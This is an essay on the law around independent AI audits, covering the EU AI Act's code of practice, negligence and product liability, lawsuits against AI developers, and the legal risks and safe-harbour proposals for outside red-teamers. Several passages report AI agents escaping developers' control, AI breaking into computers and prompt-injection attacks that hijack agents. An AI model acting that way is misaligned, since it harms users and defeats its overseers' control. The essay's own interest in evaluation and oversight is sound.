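A company selling a CV-screening tool in Europe will therefore be able to declare that it complies without an outside assessment, whereas an employer using the same tool in New York City needs an independent bias audit. The maker of a welfare model like Rotterdam's could probably assess its own model too. The Act's preamble says that outside assessment should stay limited at first because certifiers have experience mainly with product safety. This resembles the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that AI auditing isn't ready.

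Authorities can demand the company's technical documents and investigate, so a company that assesses itself may still be checked. But a regulator needs some reason to look at one hiring tool among thousands, and uninvited audits could provide one.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The main guide to complying with the AI Act for general-purpose models is a voluntary code published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones.

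Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models as well as testing them internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms as saying that evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Casper and colleagues argued for much the same in 2024.

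Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company can skip outside evaluation only if the new model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such an effort. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

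The first exception relies on the company's own comparison between models, which may be wrong. The second could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce, especially if a company offers terms so poor that no evaluator accepts them. Even when neither applies, the amount of access is open to argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They say evaluators often get little access, information or time.

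Signatories send their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also send a report on each model, normally by the time of release, and may redact it only where national security law requires this. The model report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

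The public gets much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This arrangement gives the regulator better evidence than the Illinois Act does, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the regulator is using that evidence.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer would neither choose nor pay them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

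### Alerts and complaints

Two months before these powers began, the Commission appointed a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts, who serve for two years.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but isn't being treated that way. A simple majority must support the alert, which has to name a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act doesn't oblige it to. An outside researcher with a worrying result can't issue an alert but could presumably take the evidence to a panel member.

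Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. Such complaints can now cover banned "nudification" apps. For general-purpose models, only "downstream providers", companies that build their own products on someone else's model, have a formal right under the Act to complain to the AI Office. These companies may notice problems early, but they depend on the developer they would be accusing.

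Developers' staff can report suspected breaches to the AI Office confidentially. A watchdog like the Midas Project can also write to the Office, but the Act gives it no formal right to complain there.

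## How do outside findings affect legal liability?

A regulator can decline to act on a complaint, but a court must rule on any claim properly before it. People who sue over harm from AI usually allege negligence, a defective product, a failure to warn or misleading statements. An outside finding is rarely enough to win such a case by itself, but it can show that the company should have foreseen the harm, help a court decide what reasonable care required, contradict the company's public statements, or point claimants to better evidence.

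### What a claimant can do with a finding

A company is normally negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Once an auditor has warned it about a flaw, it can't plausibly say that the flaw was a surprise. A published finding can have the same effect even if nobody at the company read it, because courts also consider what a careful company would have known. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a case in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support.

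Under US evidence rules, a court may refuse to treat an audit report as proof that a model is dangerous, because the report's author isn't there to answer questions, but still accept it as proof that the company was warned. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a bill that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law later that year. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so foreseeability now matters more in California.

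Findings also help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. If audits show that most developers test for a certain flaw, a developer that doesn't will look careless. A developer can also look careless for not following an auditor's recommendation, because the recommendation shows that a competent outsider thought the precaution was practical.

A plaintiff can sue over misleading statements without proving that the company was careless with its model. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Illinois will also ban false statements about catastrophic risk. An outside finding can help show that a statement was misleading only if it concerns the same product version and subject as the statement. The statement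 must also be specific enough for a test to refute, unlike "We take safety seriously."

Claimants can also use a finding to work out what evidence to request. If an auditor mentions failures recorded in a company's internal logs, the claimant can ask the court to order the company to disclose those logs. Even a redaction can help if the company has to describe what it removed, as it does in Illinois.

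Claimants must still show that the flaw caused their own injury, and audits help much less with this. For example, the autumn 2026 test of chatbots' voting answers can't show why any particular voter missed a deadline.

### Is the precaution worth its cost?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the judge Learned Hand offered a formula for negligence. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

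*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could fix a flaw for $1 million, and an accident caused by the flaw would do $50 million of harm. The expected loss exceeds the cost of the fix if the chance of an accident is above 2%. At first, the developer has good reason to put the chance at 1%. The expected loss is then 0.01 × $50 million, or $0.5 million, which is half the cost of the fix, so leaving the flaw in place may be reasonable. An auditor then examines the system and puts the chance at 5%. The expected loss rises to $2.5 million, and a developer that still does nothing looks negligent.

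This assumes that the fix removes the whole risk. If it only lowered the chance from 5% to 4%, it would save $0.5 million on average, and the formula would no longer require the fix.

The auditor's 5% is also an estimate. If it came from 60 realistic simulations, three of which ended in an accident, the 95% confidence range would run from about 1% to 14%, so the expected loss could be from $0.5 million to $7 million. The developer's lawyers would stress the lower figure and the claimant's lawyers the higher one. More simulations would narrow the range, and a developer that had declined to run them would have more trouble defending its uncertainty.

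Judges usually ask what a reasonable person would have done instead of asking a jury to do this sum. They also consider things the formula leaves out or handles badly, such as whether the company warned its users, broke a safety law, ignored its own rules or could have used a safer design. Industry custom counts too but isn't decisive. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

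Juries may also punish a company for weighing the cost of a fix against the cost of injuries. In the case over Ford's Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests and fixes that would have cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A company that receives a clear warning about injuries and does nothing runs a similar risk, even if it calculated that doing nothing would cost less.

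### When an audit protects the company

If the auditor in the example had confirmed the 1% estimate, the developer could have used the report in its defence. The report would show that the developer had looked for the problem and had a reason for leaving it alone. How much this helps depends on how closely what was audited matches what caused the accident. For example, a clean audit of a public chatbot is weak evidence about an in-house agent with wider permissions. An audit that recommended a fix the developer never made is probably worse for the developer than no audit.

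US courts generally don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. This rule doesn't cover warnings that arrived before the accident.

Some companies hire auditors through their lawyers, hoping that the rules protecting legal advice will keep the report out of court, but this doesn't always work. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on the breach. Capital One's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway.

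### California's abandoned shield

California considered giving audited companies much stronger protection. SB 813, its law on independent verification organisations, began in March 2025 as a bill that would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, its developer and the businesses using it could have used the certificate as a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

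The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The analysis also warns that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

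Supporters, including academics, argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date better than a government agency could, and that the bill would encourage companies to meet them. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, responded with the good point that a company that met sound standards could already tell a court so, and immunity would therefore matter most when the standards were inadequate.

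In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a far weaker protection, a "rebuttable presumption" in favour of developers. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant produced admissible evidence to the contrary. A claimant alleging negligence already has to prove a lack of care, so the presumption might have changed little in law, though it could have influenced a jury.

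By January 2026 even that provision had apparently been dropped. A Senate floor analysis from that month doesn't list it among the bill's provisions, though the analysis repeats an old cost estimate that mentions it. The industry group TechNet, which had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

The enacted law contains no liability shield. It treats an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. The text in GovBuddy refers to someone having performed an audit and doesn't say that the system must have passed, so a claimant could presumably use a critical audit just as a company could use a favourable one. The law also says that failing to follow a standard doesn't create liability by itself.

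### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national governments to write it into their own law. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Claimants under the Directive have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't need to prove negligence, so Hand's formula doesn't apply. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after release.

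A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. The Directive also lets courts presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove, although the company can try to rebut each presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
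|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

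Suppose an app recommends a dangerous insulin dose to a patient, and outside researchers have already published tests in which the app sometimes misread decimal points. If the patient sues, those tests should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the company to produce its logs, even though they don't prove that the app misread this patient's numbers. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. An uninvited audit with only black-box access could therefore lead to the release of records that the auditors had no right to see.

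Outside research could also defeat one of the company's defences. Most countries excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This test is objective, so a published method for finding the defect would count against a company that had never tried it.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to sue under a different law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them.

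### Lawsuits as a source of disclosure

American claimants can usually demand more evidence than European ones. Each side in a US lawsuit can require the other to produce relevant documents and can question its employees under oath. Court orders keep much of this evidence confidential, but some becomes public when lawyers quote it in their filings.

In its case against Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram, New Mexico obtained internal emails and messages about chatbots and filed them in court. The documents, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, showed safety staff warning about companion chatbots that could have sexual or romantic conversations with minors. The state said Mark Zuckerberg had rejected staff recommendations for stronger safeguards. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg saying explicit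 chatbots should not be available to younger users. An outsider with a test account could have learned what the chatbots would say to a child, but not that Meta's staff had objected.

A settlement can end a lawsuit before evidence becomes public at trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families who said that chatbots had harmed their children, and the evidence in those cases may now stay private.

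National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence for all twelve, which should lower each claimant's cost of obtaining it. Claims Journal reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others.

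Government lawsuits can make information public as soon as they are filed, because states often investigate before they sue. For example, the California attorney general's complaint made public OpenAI's admission that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents. Complaints still call for caution, because they present one side's case before anyone has tested it.

### The suit to stop frontier development

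On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to bar these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). They also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI.

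The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
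- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as public health.

Most of the evidence at the start of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from news reports and the companies themselves. The complaint begins with the attack on Hugging Face, adds incidents such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, and then quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for these companies to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.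 But foreseeing a danger is not in itself illegal, so the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies broke the law.

To sue under California's unfair competition law, the non-profits, as private parties, must first show that the practice they are challenging cost them money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work. The non-profits may well meet the requirement, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

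Federal courts require plaintiffs to have standing, the right to bring a case. Hunt, an AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The judge dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing, but allowed Hunt to revise four of the five claims.

The order the non-profits want may be a greater obstacle. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of AI systems evading controls credible, but thinks it is much harder to show that a court has the legal power to suspend a whole category of technology development. The companies could point out that California's legislature has regulated frontier developers without forbidding their work, and that judges often leave complicated policy choices to legislators. In September, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop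 AI Armageddon?* were already cautious about whether anyone could sue before a disaster happened.

A narrower request might be more likely to succeed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later, partly under the same law, and public prosecutors don't have to show that they lost money. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. If the judge grants that motion, an auditor could enter a frontier company under a court order, without an invitation or an audit law. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

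### When the auditor gets it wrong

A client can sue an auditor who misses something that a competent one would have found, though contracts often cap the damages. Other people who relied on the report have a harder time suing. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for ordinary negligence, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." California's Supreme Court took a similar view in 1992, limiting most such claims to people whom the auditor meant to influence. Those people may be hard to identify when the auditor knows that Illinois law requires a version of the report to be published online.

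Courts have been more willing to hear claims for physical injury. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI auditor who lets a developer advertise a model as "certified safe" could face the same argument. A report that states exactly what the auditor tested, and what it couldn't test, is safer for the auditor and more useful to readers.

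In a much larger European case, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers don't generally have to make surprise inspections or test the product, but must act on signs that something is wrong. It left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent. TÜV was acting as a notified body, a role that some assessors will also have under the AI Act.

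The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others say auditors should be legally answerable for negligence and misconduct. Such liability would discourage careless work, but if the potential damages are large enough, cautious firms will stay out of a field that already has too few auditors, or refuse to give opinions on the hardest questions. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would protect auditors from legal consequences if they follow established best practices, but they say it must not leave a "liability gap". That seems the right aim, but frontier AI doesn't yet have enough established practices for a court to tell easily who qualifies.

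### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to receive a finding about a danger, because the finding can prove that the company knew. Suppose the developer in the earlier example suspects that the chance of a $50 million accident is really 5%. An audit would cost $300,000, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range, and would lead to the $1 million fix. Spending this $1.3 million would prevent an expected loss of $2.5 million, for a net gain to society of $1.2 million.

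But the developer pays for the accident only if someone proves it liable. If it thinks claimants would succeed 20% of the time without an audit, its expected cost of doing nothing is $0.5 million. On these figures, an audit makes financial sense for the developer only if claimants would win at least 52% of the time, ignoring punitive damages and reputational harm.

The original SB 813 would have made this worse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that a business using a certified system would have had a reason not to examine the system's dangers, so that nobody could accuse the business of causing harm intentionally.

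Courts can reduce the advantage a company gains from ignorance by asking what it should have known. The EU's Directive goes further because a company's ignorance of a defect is no excuse if others could have discovered it. But both approaches depend on someone being injured, suspecting the AI system and being able to bring a case. A compulsory audit like Illinois's can take place before anyone is injured.

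## What legal risks do outside researchers and advocates run?

Companies can also use the law against the people who scrutinise them. Few researchers get sued, but a company can close a researcher's account without going to court, and a small organisation can spend a great deal defending a lawsuit even if it wins. Governments have acted against technology companies' critics too.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

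Anyone who opens an account with a chatbot agrees to the company's terms of service, and these usually ban much of what a safety test involves. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a tester has to ask it to. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that leading companies' terms prohibited outside tests for most sensitive flaws.

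"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers have lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars.

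Researchers who lose an account may also lose the means to do other work, which gives them a reason to choose milder tests. Longpre and colleagues report that some do, but their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who were already testing AI systems. Nobody knows how many others have been deterred by the terms of service from testing at all.

Most account suspensions are probably not aimed at researchers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. At that scale it can't investigate each user closely, and a researcher testing whether a model gives weapons advice looks much like a user who wants a weapon.

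### Hacking, copyright and defamation law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets prosecutors charge, and companies sue, people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A company could argue that a tester who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has exceeded their access. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI made a related accusation, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

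Researchers are safer from prosecution under this law than they used to be. In 2020, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake accounts, a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover a test for racial bias, which isn't a search for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

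Researchers who bypass a model's safeguards may also face claims under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its model's safeguards are such measures. Security researchers have an exemption. A 2023 petition asked for a similar one for research into bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles to that research came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from Section 1201.

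Some tests are legally risky even when the company approves of them, because its promise not to sue doesn't protect the tester from prosecution. For example, asking an image generator for sexual pictures of children can be a crime in itself, even if the tester only wants to know whether the safeguards work.

A company can also sue for defamation over what a researcher publishes. In the United States, a well-known company usually has to prove that the statement was false and that the researcher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. Careful researchers who keep their data are therefore fairly safe there. They face more risk in Ireland, where the law presumes that a damaging statement is false and the defendant has to prove it true.

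### X's lawsuits against two critics

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the Center published research criticising X for leaving up hate speech and disinformation. X accused the Center of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X mainly claimed that the Center had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts, and did not sue for defamation.

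The contract claim let X seek damages for lost advertising without having to prove that the research was wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, and other groups argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims in this way. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. He wrote that X was "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods", according to Fortune (2024). X said it would appeal.

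The second case has gone much better for X. In November 2023 the watchdog Media Matters reported that adverts for major brands had appeared on X beside neo-Nazi content. X sued Media Matters in Texas for business disparagement, which resembles defamation but concerns a company's trade. X said Media Matters had produced the pairings artificially by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and refreshing the page until the adverts appeared.

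If that is right, the report showed that such pairings could happen but not how often, a limit of many tests with artificial accounts. This is a good reason to doubt that many people saw the adverts there, but a much weaker reason to call the report false, since X didn't deny that they had appeared.

*X Corp's lawsuit and Texas's investigation into Media Matters for America*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the case a SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", meaning a suit intended to burden a critic with costs. A California law, which helped the Center win, lets judges throw out such suits early and make the plaintiff pay the critic's legal fees. Federal courts in Texas don't apply the Texas equivalent.

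The location of the case therefore matters a lot, and the two sides have fought over it for years. The Texas judge, who owned shares in Musk's company Tesla, let the suit proceed in August 2024 (Robertson, *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*). An appeals court found in July 2025 that the judge had not properly considered moving the case to California, which *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) calls a partial win for Media Matters. But the case was still in Texas in April 2026.

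X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters responded by suing X in California, as described in Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025). It won an order blocking the foreign cases, but an appeals court overturned it in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. By then Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). It had also laid off staff.

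On 23 April 2026 the Texas court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). The order could make people warier of working on such investigations even if Media Matters eventually wins. Media Matters is also fighting an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, which it says violates its right to free speech. The ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) supports Media Matters and calls the investigation a sham.

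Both cases concerned methods that AI auditors use, though neither concerned an AI model. The cases also affected people X never sued. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can burden critics who aren't accused of anything, because one side in a lawsuit can send it to people who aren't part of the case. In August 2025 OpenAI, which was in litigation with Elon Musk, served two subpoenas on the campaign group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at home during dinner. According to Calvin's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about California's SB 53, a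 bill Encode was then supporting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest and links to competitors. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on it.

A company has a legitimate interest in finding out whether a competitor is paying for a campaign against it, which explains OpenAI's questions about Musk. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53, since Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's corporate structure.

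Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, denied ever taking money from Musk and said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena it had received. A watchdog without insurance may have to pay for its own defence if someone sues it. Despite the subpoenas, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking California law several times in 2026.

### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country:

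- Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites
- Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who was responsible for digital policy

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said five Europeans subject to US visa bans had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to censor and demonetise people, according to DW. The government relied on a part of immigration law that covers people whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans* reports that the government also threatened to extend the list.

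Ahmed and Breton were also subject to deportation, according to *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025). The threat of deportation mattered most to Ahmed, who lives in the United States. He went to court, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The government said it objected to pressure on platforms, not to research, but many groups do both. AI Forensics, for example, counted Grok's images and then took its evidence to European regulators, which an official could describe as coercing an American platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own count of Grok images a month after the ban, so a well-known group can evidently keep working, but a foreign researcher who depends on a US visa has more to lose.

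### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies voluntarily adopt a two-part safe harbour, a promise to protect researchers who follow certain rules.

Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research. It treats their testing as authorised under computer-misuse law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The company can't have the final say on what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

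The technical part protects researchers' accounts. A company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and offers an appeal if it suspends someone. It also can't restrict research just because the results might embarrass it.

Companies worry that criminals would pretend to be researchers. This is fairly easy to address in lawsuits, because a court can look at what someone did. A person who sold a method for stealing data would get no protection by calling it research. Decisions about accounts are harder, because a company has to make them quickly, before it knows how the person will use the model's answers.

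Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could register their plans in advance, so that the company can check a suspicious account against those plans and an independent reviewer can hear appeals. Both seem workable for academics, but an artist like Southen might have no institution to vouch for them. The paper acknowledges that a company might also accept only friendly institutions. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse but say the question needs more evidence.

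A more basic weakness of voluntary promises not to sue is that the companies most inclined to sue their critics have the least reason to make them.

### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to send it. In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI. A researcher filling in the report identifies the system and its version, describes what went wrong and under what conditions, and states which policy or reasonable expectation the behaviour violates. The researcher also estimates how serious the flaw is and whom it could affect, and gives enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For an intermittent flaw, this may mean giving statistics instead of a single example.

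The report goes first to the company, which should have a programme for receiving it and a safe harbour for the sender. But AI models often share weaknesses. Suppose a researcher finds a string of text that makes one chatbot reveal private data, and the same string works on four competitors' models. If the researcher tells only the first company and publishes after the fix, readers learn how to attack the other four. The paper therefore proposes a coordination centre that would pass reports to other developers, businesses that use the models and, where appropriate, public authorities.

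### What companies have adopted

Developers have only partly adopted the safe harbour proposal. According to Stanford HAI, none of the seven developers in the 2024 review offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest. After seeing a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour from security research to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Companies can now earn a point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for disclosing their policy on suing good-faith evaluators, even if the policy is weak. Wan and colleagues based this criterion partly on the safe harbour proposal.

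In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its customers can adopt. It cites both the flaw-reporting paper and the safe harbour proposal. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. They can't withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Its guide doesn't name any company that has done so. Adopting it doesn't oblige a company to open more of its systems to testing.

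In March, OpenAI (2026) started paying for reports of safety flaws, including some that aren't security flaws in the usual sense. For example, it accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten could still do a lot of damage to a product with a billion users. The programme excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, although OpenAI runs private schemes for some of these. OpenAI requires testers in its scheme for biological risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they may be paid for a finding they can't publish.

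Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. According to CyberScoop, the policy defines good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and allows only the steps needed to prove that one exists. These terms suit a search for a single security flaw better than a study of bias, which may need thousands of prompts.

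None of these schemes amounts to the coordination centre that the 2025 paper proposed. A researcher whose finding affects five companies may still have to deal with a different set of rules for each.

### Employees who speak to outsiders

Employees face different risks. They can lose their jobs or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks at frontier developers. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate.

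The law doesn't list outside auditors among the people these employees can safely tell. An OpenAI employee with a serious worry therefore has clearer protection when writing to the attorney general than when talking to an embedded evaluator. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

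## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

An auditor can depend on the company it audits for its fee, future work, access to the systems and permission to publish, and its staff may have friends there. Employees may hesitate to confide in an auditor who seems close to their managers, and the public has similar reasons for caution. Government testers avoid some of these ties to the company, but they answer to politicians.

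### Fees, future work and free access

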